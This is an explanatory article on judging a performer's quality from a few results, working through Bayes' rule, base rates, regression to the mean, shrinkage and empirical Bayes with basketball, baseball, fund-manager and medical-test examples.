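# Judging quality from a few performances: when a streak is evidence and when it is noise

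## What can a few results tell an observer about a performer?

Judging a performer, such as a basketball player or a fund manager, from a handful of results is a problem in statistical inference. The observer has to estimate how well the performer will do over the long run, but each result depends partly on the performer and partly on chance, and the observer cannot see how much each contributed. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for calculating how much new evidence should change an earlier opinion.

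A newcomer at a basketball club makes her first five shots. One coach concludes that she has talent. Another replies that five shots are a small sample. Both remarks are reasonable, and we can use a few numbers to find out what, if anything, the coaches disagree about.

### Quality and luck

Quality here means a performer's underlying level, which nobody can observe directly. An example is the share of shots a basketball player would make over many thousands of attempts. Luck, or noise, is everything else that affects a result, such as a favorable bounce off the rim or a careless defender.

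The mix of talent and luck varies a great deal from one activity to another, and in baseball it can be measured unusually cleanly. A batting average is the share of a hitter's official turns at bat that end in a hit. Albert (2026), in *Batting Average as the Product of Two Rates*, split it into the rate at which a hitter avoids striking out and the rate at which the remaining turns become hits, which he calls the finishing rate. Across major-league seasons from 2004 to 2025, the median correlation between a hitter's rate in one season and the same rate in the next was 0.86 for strikeout avoidance and 0.44 for finishing. For the 2025 season, he estimated that talent accounted for 91% of the variation between hitters in strikeout avoidance and 37% of the variation in finishing.

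The two rates contained almost the same amount of luck, but on the scale Albert used, hitters' true ability to avoid strikeouts varied about four times as much as their true ability to finish. Golf is a more extreme case. According to *Putting Skill as Nearly Indistinguishable from Noise* (2025), professionals on the PGA Tour differ so little in putting ability that a full season of data gives statistically significant evidence of putting skill for only a handful of them, compared with dozens for driving and approach play. When performers are nearly equal, even a long record reveals little about any one of them. An observer therefore needs to know how much a group's members differ in ability before interpreting five results from one of them.

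### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose newcomers to the club come in two types. A good shooter makes 80% of her shots and an ordinary one makes 50%. Real shooters vary continuously in skill, but two types are enough to show the mechanism.

Before the newcomer takes a shot, a coach has some probability that she is good. This is the prior. Its natural source is the base rate, meaning how common good shooters are among the club's newcomers. The probability that the coach holds after seeing the results is the posterior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false; if one newcomer in ten is good, the odds that a given newcomer is good are 1 to 9. In this form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) derives along with several others, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

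posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under the other. If a good shooter makes any one shot with probability 0.8 and an ordinary shooter with probability 0.5, one success has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The probability of making five in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, for the good shooter and 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, for the ordinary one, so the run has a likelihood ratio of 1.6⁵, or about 10.5.

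Whether 10.5 is enough to call her good depends on the base rate.

| Good shooters among newcomers | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability that she is good | Chance that she makes the next shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 10.5 to 1 | 91% | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 1.17 to 1 | 54% | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 0.11 to 1 | 10% | 53% |

The last row surprises many people, but counting the shooters makes it easier to accept. Among 1,000 newcomers at that base rate, 10 are good and 990 are ordinary. About 3 of the good shooters and about 31 of the ordinary ones will make their first five shots. A newcomer with a perfect start is therefore probably an ordinary shooter who got lucky.

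The same arithmetic applies to medical and drug tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* describes Joe, a random member of a population in which 3% use heroin. He tests positive on a test that catches 95% of users and clears 90% of non-users. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, slightly below that of five straight baskets, and the probability that Joe is a user rises from 3% to 22.7%. The entry calls the result strong incremental evidence, because the probability has risen so much, but weak total evidence, because Joe is still probably not a user. By the same distinction, the first coach is right that the five shots strengthen the case for talent about tenfold, and the second may be right that the case remains weak.

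If both coaches accept the figures of 80% and 50%, they must also accept the likelihood ratio of 10.5. They can then disagree only about how common good shooters are at the club, and they can largely settle that by looking up how earlier newcomers turned out.

An ordinary shooter makes five shots in a row only 3% of the time, but if one newcomer in ten is good, a newcomer who does it still has a 46% chance of being ordinary. Treating the 3% as the chance that she is ordinary ignores the base rate. Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I*, identify two faults in this kind of reasoning, which is common in the interpretation of significance tests. It leaves out how plausible the dull explanation (here, that she is ordinary) was to begin with. It also overlooks that results which are unusual under the dull explanation may be unusual under the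 exciting one too. In this example, two good shooters in three would have missed at least one of the five shots.

### When results can be multiplied

Multiplying 1.6 by itself five times is valid only if the shots are independent given the newcomer's quality. If someone already knew whether the newcomer was good or ordinary, the result of one shot would not help them predict the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that the outcomes of separate observations are usually independent once the hypothesis is fixed, and that their likelihoods then multiply.

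Under this assumption a coach can update after every shot. With a base rate of 1 in 10, the probability that the newcomer is good rises from 10% to 15% after the first success, then to 22%, 31%, 42% and 54% after the next four. A miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which almost cancels two successes, so a miss on the sixth shot would lower the probability to about 32%. The order of hits and misses doesn't affect the final probability.

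The assumption can fail badly. Suppose a fund manager has five winning investments, all bets on the same industry, so that they win or lose together. The manager's success rates are the same as the shooter's, 80% if good and 50% if ordinary. The five wins amount to one result, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and raise a prior of 10% only to 15%. An observer who counted them as five results would arrive at 54%.

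### Regression to the mean

The last column of the table gives the chance that the newcomer makes her sixth shot. This is the average of the two success rates, 80% and 50%, weighted by the posterior probability of each type. At a base rate of 1 in 10, the chance is 66%, even though she made all of her first five shots.

If a large number of newcomers with perfect starts each took five more shots, they would make 3.3 of them on average. A coach might blame the drop on complacency or nerves, but every shooter in this example is exactly as good as before. The average falls because some of them were ordinary shooters who had good luck, and the luck does not carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When an observer picks out performers for an extreme result, their next results tend on average to be closer to the average of the group they came from. The fall here is only partial,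 since newcomers with perfect starts make about 66% of their next shots, compared with 53% for all newcomers.

The same thing happens with real records. In 2025 the baseball player Aaron Judge got a hit in 47.0% of his at-bats that did not end in a strikeout, compared with 33.4% for the league. Albert estimates Judge's underlying rate at about 38.0%, which is still very good but removes about two thirds of his apparent advantage over the league.

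People who do not expect regression to the mean tend to invent causes for it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a discussion with experienced flight instructors, who had noticed that trainees usually landed worse after praise for an exceptionally smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. The instructors concluded that criticism helps and praise does harm. But luck plays a part in both exceptionally smooth landings and rough ones, so the next landing would probably have been more ordinary even if the instructor had said nothing.

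### Lasting quality or a passing rise in form

A streak can suggest that a player is a good shooter, or that she is shooting well today. The second claim describes a hot hand, a temporary rise in a performer's chance of success. Researchers have disputed for decades whether the hot hand exists. The calculations above concern the first claim, since they treat the newcomer's success rate as fixed.

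Five successes alone cannot show whether a newcomer is a good shooter or an ordinary one having a good afternoon. An ordinary shooter whose chance had risen to 80% for one afternoon would make five in a row as often as a shooter who makes 80% all year. If the newcomer is good, she should still be making about 80% next month, whereas an ordinary shooter should be back at 50%. The difference may hardly matter to a coach deciding who takes the next shot, but it matters a great deal to a club deciding whether to offer a three-year contract.

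A hot hand would also mean that the newcomer's shots were not independent given her quality. Even someone who knew her long-run rate precisely could learn something about her next shot from the last few.

### What "the sample is small" means

The second coach's objection is true, but it is about quantity. In Bayes' rule, the number of results matters only through the likelihood ratio. Fewer results usually mean a ratio closer to 1, and so a smaller change in the odds. But the ratio doesn't become exactly 1 below some minimum number of results, so the observer can't ignore what happened just because the results are few. The newcomer's first basket alone justified a move from 10% to 15%.

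In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, two thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and one third are another, and the majority is either red or white. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, the odds that the urn is mostly red are now 8 to 1 for the first person and 16 to 1 for the second. Each red ball doubles the odds and each white ball halves them, so only the surplus of red over white matters, which is three for the first person and four for the second. The larger sample is stronger evidence, but its odds are only twice as high despite four times as many draws.

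A coach can use the two-type model to calculate the limits of a small sample. A shooter who never misses is only 32 times more likely than an ordinary one to make five in a row, because the ordinary shooter does so once in 32 tries on average. No record of five attempts can therefore favour any rival hypothesis over "ordinary" by more than 32 to 1. If one newcomer in a hundred were such a perfect shooter and the rest were ordinary, five straight makes would raise the probability that a newcomer was perfect to only about 24%. Five shots are nearly useless for fine distinctions, since making all five favours an 80% shooter over a 70% shooter by less than 2 to 1. More attempts quickly strengthen the evidence, however. Ten successes in a row have a likelihood ratio of about 110 for good against ordinary, which would raise a 1-in-100 prior probability of being good to slightly above even odds.

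Research psychologists have had much the same argument about small experiments, which tend to have low power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real effect. Lengersdorff and Lamm, writing in the Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths*, advise readers to judge a finished result by its evidential value instead of dismissing it because the test had low power. In a hypothetical pair of experiments that Lewandowsky describes in the Psychonomic Society's *We want more power*, a significant result from the low-power experiment is 9.3 times more likely if the effect is real than if it is not, compared with 1.83 times for the high-power one. Power indicates beforehand how informative an experiment will probably be, while likelihood ratios like these measure how informative its data were.

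*Can I trust this paper?* (2025) warns that significant findings from small samples tend to exaggerate the size of an effect, and that low statistical power worsens publication bias, the tendency for positive findings to be published while negative ones are not. Both warnings apply to the newcomer. Her five shots suggest that her long-run rate is high, but 100% is a poor estimate of it. The ratio of 10.5 also assumes that the coach would have heard about those first five shots whatever the result, which is false if a friend mentioned her only because she made them all.

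## How far should a few good results move the estimate?

A real shooter's long-run success rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so a coach usually wants to estimate a newcomer's rate as well as decide whether she is good or ordinary. Bayes' rule works much as it did with two types, except that the prior now spreads its probability over every possible rate. The newcomer's results make some rates more probable and others less. The average of the adjusted distribution is both the coach's estimate of her rate and the chance that she makes her next shot.

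### A rule for successes and failures

When each result is a success or a failure, statisticians usually describe the prior with a beta distribution. This is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b, and Beta(a, b) gives each success rate p a density proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The average rate under this prior is a/(a + b), and larger values of a and b make the curve narrower around that average.

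Suppose the newcomer then makes s of her first n shots. If the shots are independent given her quality, a shooter with rate p produces this record with a probability proportional to pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this quantity, and multiplying powers of the same number means adding the exponents:

pᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹

This is another beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + n − s in place of b. Its average is

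estimate = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore works like an earlier record of a successes and b failures, to which the coach adds the new results. The same formula can also take the form of a weighted average:

estimate = n/(n + k) × (observed success rate) + k/(n + k) × (group average), where k = a + b

The number k is the prior strength. After k shots, the newcomer's own record and the group average should get equal weight, and before that the group average should get more. Statisticians call this pull toward the group average "shrinkage".

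At two hypothetical clubs, the average newcomer makes half her shots. Newcomers' success rates vary widely at the first club, following a Beta(5, 5) distribution, and are nearly alike at the second, following Beta(50, 50). A newcomer at each club makes her first five shots.

| | Newcomers differ widely, Beta(5, 5) | Newcomers nearly alike, Beta(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of rates covering about two thirds of newcomers | 35% to 65% | 45% to 55% |
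| Prior strength | 10 shots | 100 shots |
| Weight on her own five shots | 33% | 5% |
| Estimate after five successes in five attempts | 67% | 52% |
| Straight successes needed to reach an estimate of 67% | 5 | 50 |

The same streak raises the estimate by 17 percentage points at one club and 2 at the other. Two coaches who agree on how good the average newcomer is can still disagree sharply about a perfect start if they differ on how much newcomers vary. PGA Tour professionals are almost equal in putting ability, so putting on the tour is closer to the Beta(50, 50) club.

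Even where newcomers differ widely, an estimate of 67% is uncertain. The five baskets have reduced the standard deviation of the coach's distribution, a measure of its spread, only from 15 percentage points to 12. Each basket also raises the estimate by less than the one before. The first raises it from 50% to 54.5%, and the fifth from 64.3% to 66.7%.

### A rule for measured results

Many results are quantities, such as a fund's annual return or the gain in a class's test scores. If both quality and luck follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the estimate is again a weighted average in which the record gets weight n/(n + k). The prior strength is now

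k = (variance of luck in one result) / (variance of quality between performers)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. To see why, note that averaging n results divides the variance of luck by n. Bayes' rule weights the performer's average and the group average by their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. If L is the variance of luck and Q the variance of quality, the record has precision n/L and the prior has precision 1/Q, so the record's share of the total is n/(n + L/Q). The beta rule fits the same pattern. Under Beta(5, 5), the average variance of luck in one shot is 0.227 and the variance of quality is 0.0227, which gives a ratio of 10.

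Suppose that the average fund manager matches the market, that managers' true annual advantage has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that luck in a single year has a standard deviation of 10 points. The prior strength is then 10²/2², or 25 years. If a manager beats the market by an average of 6 points a year over five years, that record gets a weight of 5/(5 + 25), and the manager's estimated advantage is 1 point a year. If the standard deviation of true advantage were 4 points instead of 2, the prior strength would drop to about 6 years and the estimate would rise to 2.7 points.

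Both rules assume a particular shape for the prior, and the shape can matter as much as the spread. In the two-type model with one good shooter in ten, five straight successes gave a 66% chance of making the next shot. A beta prior with the same average and standard deviation gives only 60%. In the two-type group, most of the spread comes from a few players who are far better than the rest, and a perfect start is good evidence that a player is one of them. A coach who expects rare stars among many ordinary players should therefore react more strongly to a streak than the beta rule suggests.

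### Eighteen baseball players

Baseball is a good test of shrinkage because a player's short early-season record can be checked against a much longer later one. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of 1970 to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. They wanted at least one extreme case, so they included Roberto Clemente, an outstanding hitter who had started with 18 hits in 45 at-bats, an average of .400. Records of equal length kept the mathematics simple, so the other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

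The raw forecast assumed that each player would continue at his early average. After a transformation that made the variance due to luck about equal for all players, the shrunken forecast gave each player's own record a weight of 0.209 and the group average of .265 a weight of 0.791. Six of the players show the pattern.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken forecast | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
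| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Efron and Morris scored each set of forecasts by adding up the players' squared errors. On the transformed scale, the total was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Albert (2024), in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium*, gives the totals in ordinary batting averages as 0.077 and 0.022. The shrunken forecast was closer for 15 of the 18 players, and for Clemente it was worse by only .002.

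However, the cruder forecast of .265 for all 18 players does almost as well, with a total squared error of about 0.024. Nearly all of the improvement came from moving toward the group average, and the 45 at-bats added little information about which players were better. Efron and Morris picked the example because they expected shrinkage to work well in it, so other data may show a smaller gain.

### Estimating the prior from other performers

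The shrinkage rule needs a group average and a prior strength, and a coach may know neither. Efron and Morris estimated both from the 18 records themselves. Learning the prior from the results of many similar performers is called empirical Bayes. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, describes it as a compromise between direct evidence, such as a player's own at-bats, and indirect evidence, such as other players' at-bats.

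Estimating the prior strength means comparing the actual spread of the records with the spread that luck alone would produce. Over 45 at-bats, luck gives a .265 hitter's average a standard deviation of about .066. The 18 early averages had a standard deviation of about .070, so the hitters' records were scarcely more spread out than those of 18 identical players would have been. With N performers, the formula for the weight on a player's own record is

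weight = 1 − (N − 3) × (variance of luck in a record) / (sum of squared deviations from the group average)

If the players were identical, this weight would average zero. It approaches 1 when differences in quality swamp the luck.

A weight of 0.209 after 45 at-bats implies a prior strength of about 170 at-bats. With that prior, the estimate for a hitter who opened the season with five hits in five at-bats should rise only from .265 to .286. But 18 players are too few to estimate the prior strength precisely. Using N − 1 instead of N − 3, which makes little difference in a large group, would halve the weight here and more than double the prior strength.

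An observer who treats an estimated prior as if it were known will be overconfident. *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (Efron, 2019) gives an example with 20 performers in which Carl Morris's correction widens the range of plausible values for one of them by 22%. Even with this correction, shrinkage can give narrower ranges than a player's own record does. Albert reports that when Morris returned to the 18 hitters in 1983, his ranges were much shorter than the conventional ones and contained all 18 later averages, while the conventional ranges contained 17.

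Shrinkage also has a mathematical justification that does not depend on a prior. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein considered three or more unknown quantities, each measured once with normally distributed luck of the same variance. They proved that shrinking the measurements toward any fixed guess, by an amount calculated from the data, gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true quantities are. Shrinking toward the measurements' own average, as in the baseball study, requires at least four quantities. The gain is small if the guess is poor, and the theorem does not guarantee a better estimate for any single performer.

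When records differ in length, shrinkage can reverse a ranking. Under Beta(5, 5), a shooter who has made 5 out of 5 gets an estimate of 67%, and one who has made 70 out of 100 gets 68%. Efron and Morris found such a reversal in data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 36 cities in El Salvador. The top city had 29% more infections than its age profile predicted, but its sample was so small that luck had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and shrinkage cut the excess to 3.5%. The second city's excess of 21% came from a much larger sample, so shrinkage cut it only to 19%, which moved that city into first place.

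An observer who only has to choose the best performers can tolerate some error in the prior. Coey and Hung (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, estimated a prior from more than 4,000 internet experiments and used it to simulate picking the best 10%. As the number of experiments, n, grew, the loss from using an estimated prior instead of the true one shrank in proportion to 1/n, while the error in the prior itself shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. A slightly wrong prior changes the decision only for candidates near the cut-off, and swapping two candidates of nearly equal value makes little difference.

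### Which performers belong in the comparison group?

All of this assumes that the other performers are a fair guide to the one being judged. That was doubtful for Clemente, since Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that he was an exceptional hitter. They proposed a limit on how far an estimate may move from a player's own record, which improves forecasts for players who really are exceptional but worsens them for those who have merely been lucky or unlucky. One version of the limit raised Clemente's forecast from .290 to .334, close to the .346 that he went on to hit. It also lowered Munson's from .244 to .233, and he went on to hit .316.

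The comparison group matters even more for a rookie, who has no earlier seasons. Brown (2008), in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, calculated separate batting averages for pitchers and everyone else in the first half of the 2005 season, because hitting well is not a priority for pitchers. The table applies the beta rule to a rookie with five hits in his first five at-bats. For simplicity, every row uses the prior strength of 170 from the 1970 data.

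| Comparison group | Group average | Estimate after five hits in five at-bats |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpitchers | .255 | .276 |
| Pitchers | .153 | .177 |
| All batters | .240 | .262 |

The streak adds slightly more than .02 to the estimate, whichever comparison group the observer uses. Moving the rookie from the pitchers to the nonpitchers adds about .10, so an observer who argues about the five hits but takes the comparison group for granted overlooks the larger effect.

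An observer who doesn't know whether the rookie is a pitcher can apply Bayes' rule to the groups as well. In Brown's data, nonpitchers outnumbered pitchers by 6 to 1. Under the priors in the table, five straight hits are about 11 times as probable from a nonpitcher, so the odds that the rookie is a nonpitcher rise to about 67 to 1. Weighting the nonpitcher and pitcher estimates by these odds gives .275. The .262 in the last row is too low because it is pulled toward an average that includes pitchers, even though his five hits almost rule out his being one.

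Brown also tested how well first-half records predicted second-half averages. When he treated all batters as one group, the worst method he tried was assuming that each player would repeat his first-half average. Predicting the overall average for everyone had 15% less squared error, and the best shrinkage method had 49% less. That method assumed nothing about the shape of the prior, so it could partly detect that the weakest hitters formed a separate group. When Brown separated pitchers from nonpitchers, predicting the group average for every player cut the error by 62% among nonpitchers and 87% among pitchers, and no shrinkage method did much better on a measure that counted all players equally.

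Good hitters get more at-bats, so the length of a player's record is evidence of his quality, but standard shrinkage rules don't use it. In the same data, one such rule estimated the prior by giving most weight to players with long records, who tended to be good hitters with similar averages. It therefore underestimated how much batters differ and shrank all their averages too far, so its error was only 10% lower than that of the raw averages. A similar rule that weighted all players equally had an error 41% lower than that of the raw averages.

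### When several groups fit

The case of pitchers is easy because the division is obvious and both groups are large. But a rookie might be a left-handed catcher aged 23 from a particular college, and each fact suggests a different comparison group. Liu and Meng (2015), in *There is Individualized Treatment. Why Not Individualized Inference?*, describe a similar choice facing a doctor who wants to predict how a drug will work on a 50-year-old man. The average result for everyone in a clinical trial is a poor guide, because the trial includes people unlike him. But if the doctor uses only patients who match him in every respect, she will have few or none left, and the average of a few patients will be mostly luck. Liu and Meng call this a trade-off between relevance and robustness, and they doubt that any one degree of matching is right for all problems.

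Efron shows how much the estimate can depend on the choice of comparison group. Researchers scanned the brains of six dyslexic children and six others, then calculated a score for the difference between the two groups of children at each of 15,443 locations. Efron picked one location whose score, after an adjustment for its position, was 2.3, and estimated the true value behind it using five different comparison groups.

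| Locations in the comparison group | Number | Estimate of the true value | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,443 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Within 20 units of distance | 10,462 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Within 10 units | 5,249 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| Within 5 units | 2,401 | 1.40 | 0.06 |
| Same distance from the back of the brain | 186 | 1.32 | 0.15 |

The estimate more than doubles as the group narrows, and its standard error also more than doubles with the smallest group. The standard errors measure only the uncertainty within each group, not how much the estimate changes with the choice of group. Efron notes that they understate even the uncertainty within a group, because neighboring locations have related scores.

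Using every available case can also hide real effects. In *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference*, Mukhopadhyay and Wang (2020) built a set of 3,565 cases in which 15 effects were real and luck varied far more in some parts of the data than in others. A standard method that judged each case against the whole set found 3 of the 15 and wrongly flagged 229 others. Their alternative starts with the distribution of all the cases and adjusts it to fit those that resemble the case being judged, so it uses the full data without treating every case as equally relevant.

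Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class that the observer picks. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this also affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief, although many regard it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. A coach who uses Bayes' rule, for example, still has to get her prior from somewhere. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* concludes that statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently when someone makes predictions about many people at once, but cannot solve it for one individual.

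Choosing a comparison group requires some knowledge of the subject. Efron (2010), in *Rejoinder*, asks readers to imagine that the 18 batting averages are cure rates for 18 experimental drugs. The arithmetic would be the same, but whether results for 17 of the drugs help estimate the cure rate of the 18th would depend on how the drugs work. A coach should likewise prefer groupings with a plausible connection to shooting, such as a newcomer's previous level of play, and should choose them before looking at her results.

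When a broad group and a narrow one both seem relevant, the coach can combine them by applying shrinkage twice. Suppose newcomers to the club make 50% of their shots on average, but six earlier newcomers from this player's school had true rates averaging 62%. Six players are a small sample of the school, so the 62% is partly luck too. If schools differ so little that a school's average deserves as much weight as the club's only after 12 players, the school's 62% gets a weight of 6/18, and the estimated average for the school is 54%. Using this as the group average with a prior strength of 10, the coach estimates 69% for a newcomer with five successes in five attempts. She would have estimated 67% using the club's average and 75% using the school's unadjusted 62%.

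This kind of subdivision helps more when the groups differ more. It mattered a great deal for pitchers, but in another of Efron and Morris's examples, with 17 quantities from a computer simulation, shrinking two subgroups separately reduced the total squared error only from 10.2 to 9.9.

The coach can also allow that a performer may belong to none of the groups she has in mind. Efron illustrates this with an artificial case in which one performer scores 5, luck has a standard deviation of 1, and 47 of 50 comparable performers score lower. Based on the score alone, the most likely value of the performer's quality is 5. Taking the other 50 into account lowers it to 3.8 and leaves an 18% chance that the true value is above 5. Efron then assumes a 5% prior probability that a performer comes from a different, much more varied population. The score of 5 raises that probability to about 9% for this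 performer, and the chance that the true value is above 5 rises to 21%.

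## Why can a streak be evidence of quality when every attempt is independent?

The coach believes the newcomer's shots are independent given her quality. The coach also puts her chance of making the sixth shot at 66% after five successes, up from 53% before she took any. These beliefs seem to conflict, because if the shots are independent, it is hard to see how the first five can bear on the sixth.

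A shooter's attempts are independent given her quality, so a streak can still be evidence of what that quality is. A good shooter makes her sixth shot 80% of the time and an ordinary one makes it 50% of the time, whatever happened on the first five. Five successes change only how much weight the coach gives each rate when he averages them to predict the sixth shot. If he already knew she was ordinary, he would put her chance of making it at 50% whatever her record.

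Coin flips are independent, but five heads in a row teach an observer nothing mainly because he is already sure that the coin is fair. If he has even a little doubt, the heads become evidence about the coin. O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*, discusses a Belgian euro coin that two statisticians spun 250 times, getting 140 heads. Suppose an observer had expected the coin's long-run share of heads to be 50%, with a standard deviation of only 1 percentage point. After the 250 spins, he should put the chance of another head at about 50.5%. A coach knows far less about a newcomer than this observer knows about coins, so her results should change his estimate much more.

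### The covariance between two results

Suppose 1,000 newcomers each take two shots, and 100 of them are good shooters. On average, 530 make the first shot, and 289 of those (54.5%) also make the second. Of the 470 who miss the first, 241 (51.3%) make the second. No shooter's first result affects her second. Those who made the first shot do better on the second because 15% of them are good shooters, compared with 4% of those who missed.

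A simple formula gives the size of this effect. Let q be a performer's quality, and let x₁ and x₂ be two of her results, each scored 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The covariance of x₁ and x₂ measures how far they tend to be high or low together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

For a performer with quality q, independence makes the average of x₁x₂ equal to q × q. Across all performers, the average of x₁x₂ is therefore the average of q². Each result on its own averages the same as q. Putting these together gives

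covariance = average of q² − (average of q)² = variance of quality

A random newcomer at the club has a 0.53 chance of making each shot and a 0.289 chance of making both. Multiplying the two separate chances gives 0.2809. The difference, 0.0081, is the variance of quality among these newcomers.

O'Neill proves the result for measured quantities as well as successes and failures. Dividing the covariance by the total variance of a single result gives the correlation:

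correlation = (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + average variance of luck) = 1/(1 + k)

Here k is again the prior strength. For two shots by one newcomer, the correlation is 0.09 under Beta(5, 5), where newcomers differ widely, and 0.01 under Beta(50, 50), where they are nearly alike. For two years of a fund manager's returns, with a prior strength of 25 years, it is 0.04. Even with correlations this small, many results together can provide a lot of information. For example, when the correlation between any two shots is 0.09, a record of 100 shots should get 91% of the weight.

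In this setting, a success never makes a later failure more likely, because a variance cannot be negative. So there is no support here for the idea that a successful shooter is "due" a miss.

O'Neill uses the result to criticize statisticians who treat quality as a fixed but unknown constant. They regard the attempts as independent, yet they use early outcomes to estimate the constant and predict later ones. He thinks they cannot explain how strongly the early outcomes should count. The criticism is somewhat weaker when the performer comes from a known group, because anyone can count how many of the 1,000 newcomers made both shots, whatever they think probability means.

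### Pooling good and bad players

A spectator who could not tell the newcomers apart might put all their shots in one table. If he saw that shots went in more often after a success than after a miss, he might conclude that making a shot improves a player's next one. Wardrop (1995) suggests in *Simpson's Paradox and the Hot Hand in Basketball* that many fans make this mistake. He reanalyzed free throws, the unguarded shots awarded after a foul, by nine Boston Celtics players over two seasons. Two of the players, Larry Bird and Rick Robey, illustrate the problem.

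| | Made the second shot after making the first | Made the second shot after missing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 251 of 285 (88%) | 48 of 53 (91%) |
| Robey | 54 of 91 (59%) | 49 of 80 (61%) |
| Both together | 305 of 376 (81%) | 97 of 133 (73%) |

Each man did slightly better after a miss, but their combined success rate was 8 percentage points higher after a success. This happened because Bird, by far the better shooter, supplied 76% of the pairs that began with a success but only 40% of those that began with a miss. When a pattern holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined, it is called Simpson's paradox.

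The nine players combined made 78.9% of their second free throws after making the first and 74.3% after missing it, a statistically significant difference. Individually, four players did better after a success and five after a miss, and none of the individual patterns was convincing. In an earlier survey, 68 of 100 keen fans said that a player is more likely to make his second free throw after making the first. Wardrop thinks fans are unlikely to remember separate figures for thousands of players. He conjectures, without having tested it, that they remember something like the combined figures, in which case they have noticed a real pattern and misread it.

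Pooling also explains only part of the Celtics' gap. Wardrop's figures for individual players imply that combining the nine would have produced a gap of about 2.7 points instead of 4.6 if each player's two shots had been independent. The rest reflects a slight tendency for a player's successes to go together, which is small enough in these data to be luck.

Some of that tendency remains in a much larger dataset. Yaari and Eisenmann (2011), in *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, examined the free throws from five regular seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA). In each season's pooled data, the success rate was 5 to 7 percentage points higher after a success than after a miss. When the researchers calculated each player's rates separately and then averaged them, the gap was 1 to 5 percentage points. Lasting differences in quality between players therefore explain much of the pooled gap,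 but probably not all of it.

The pooled table is still the right one for some purposes, such as predicting a stranger's free throws. A visitor who sees a stranger make one should think the stranger a little more likely to make the next, because the stranger is now more likely to be a good shooter. It would be a mistake to make the same adjustment for Bird, whose success rate was already well known. Wardrop at first considered the pooled analysis simply incorrect, but later decided he had been too hasty.

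*When it is Adaptive to Follow Streaks* (Burns, 2003) recounts a similar argument among financial economists about shares. Shares that have recently done well tend to go on doing well for a while. Conrad and Kaul proposed in 1998 that some shares have higher average returns than others, so an investor who buys recent winners tends to pick those. Jegadeesh and Titman objected that this strategy works best over periods of up to nine months, whereas the effect of a lasting difference between shares should not wear off.

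### Why the order of results does not matter

If quality is fixed at q, any particular sequence of s successes in n attempts has probability qˢ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˢ, which depends on the number of successes but not their order. Suppose the newcomer follows her five successes with five misses. The likelihood ratio for good against ordinary becomes 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ / 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.11, and the probability that she is good falls from 54% to about 1%. It would be the same if she had alternated successes and misses from the start. At the club where newcomers' rates follow Beta(5, 5), either record would leave the estimate at 50%, where it began.

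Five successes in a row out of ten shots are no stronger evidence of quality than five scattered ones. If a shooter makes exactly five of ten, all 252 possible arrangements of her successes are equally likely, whatever her quality. The successes are consecutive in six of those arrangements, so a good shooter and an ordinary one who each make five have the same 2.4% chance of making them in a row. A streak is evidence of quality because it contains many successes in few attempts, so a coach who has already counted the successes and attempts should not add a bonus for the streak.

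Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable when an observer gives the same probability to every reordering of it. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) gives the example of the sequences 011, 101 and 110, which must be equally probable. Exchangeability is weaker than independence because it allows early results to be informative about later ones.

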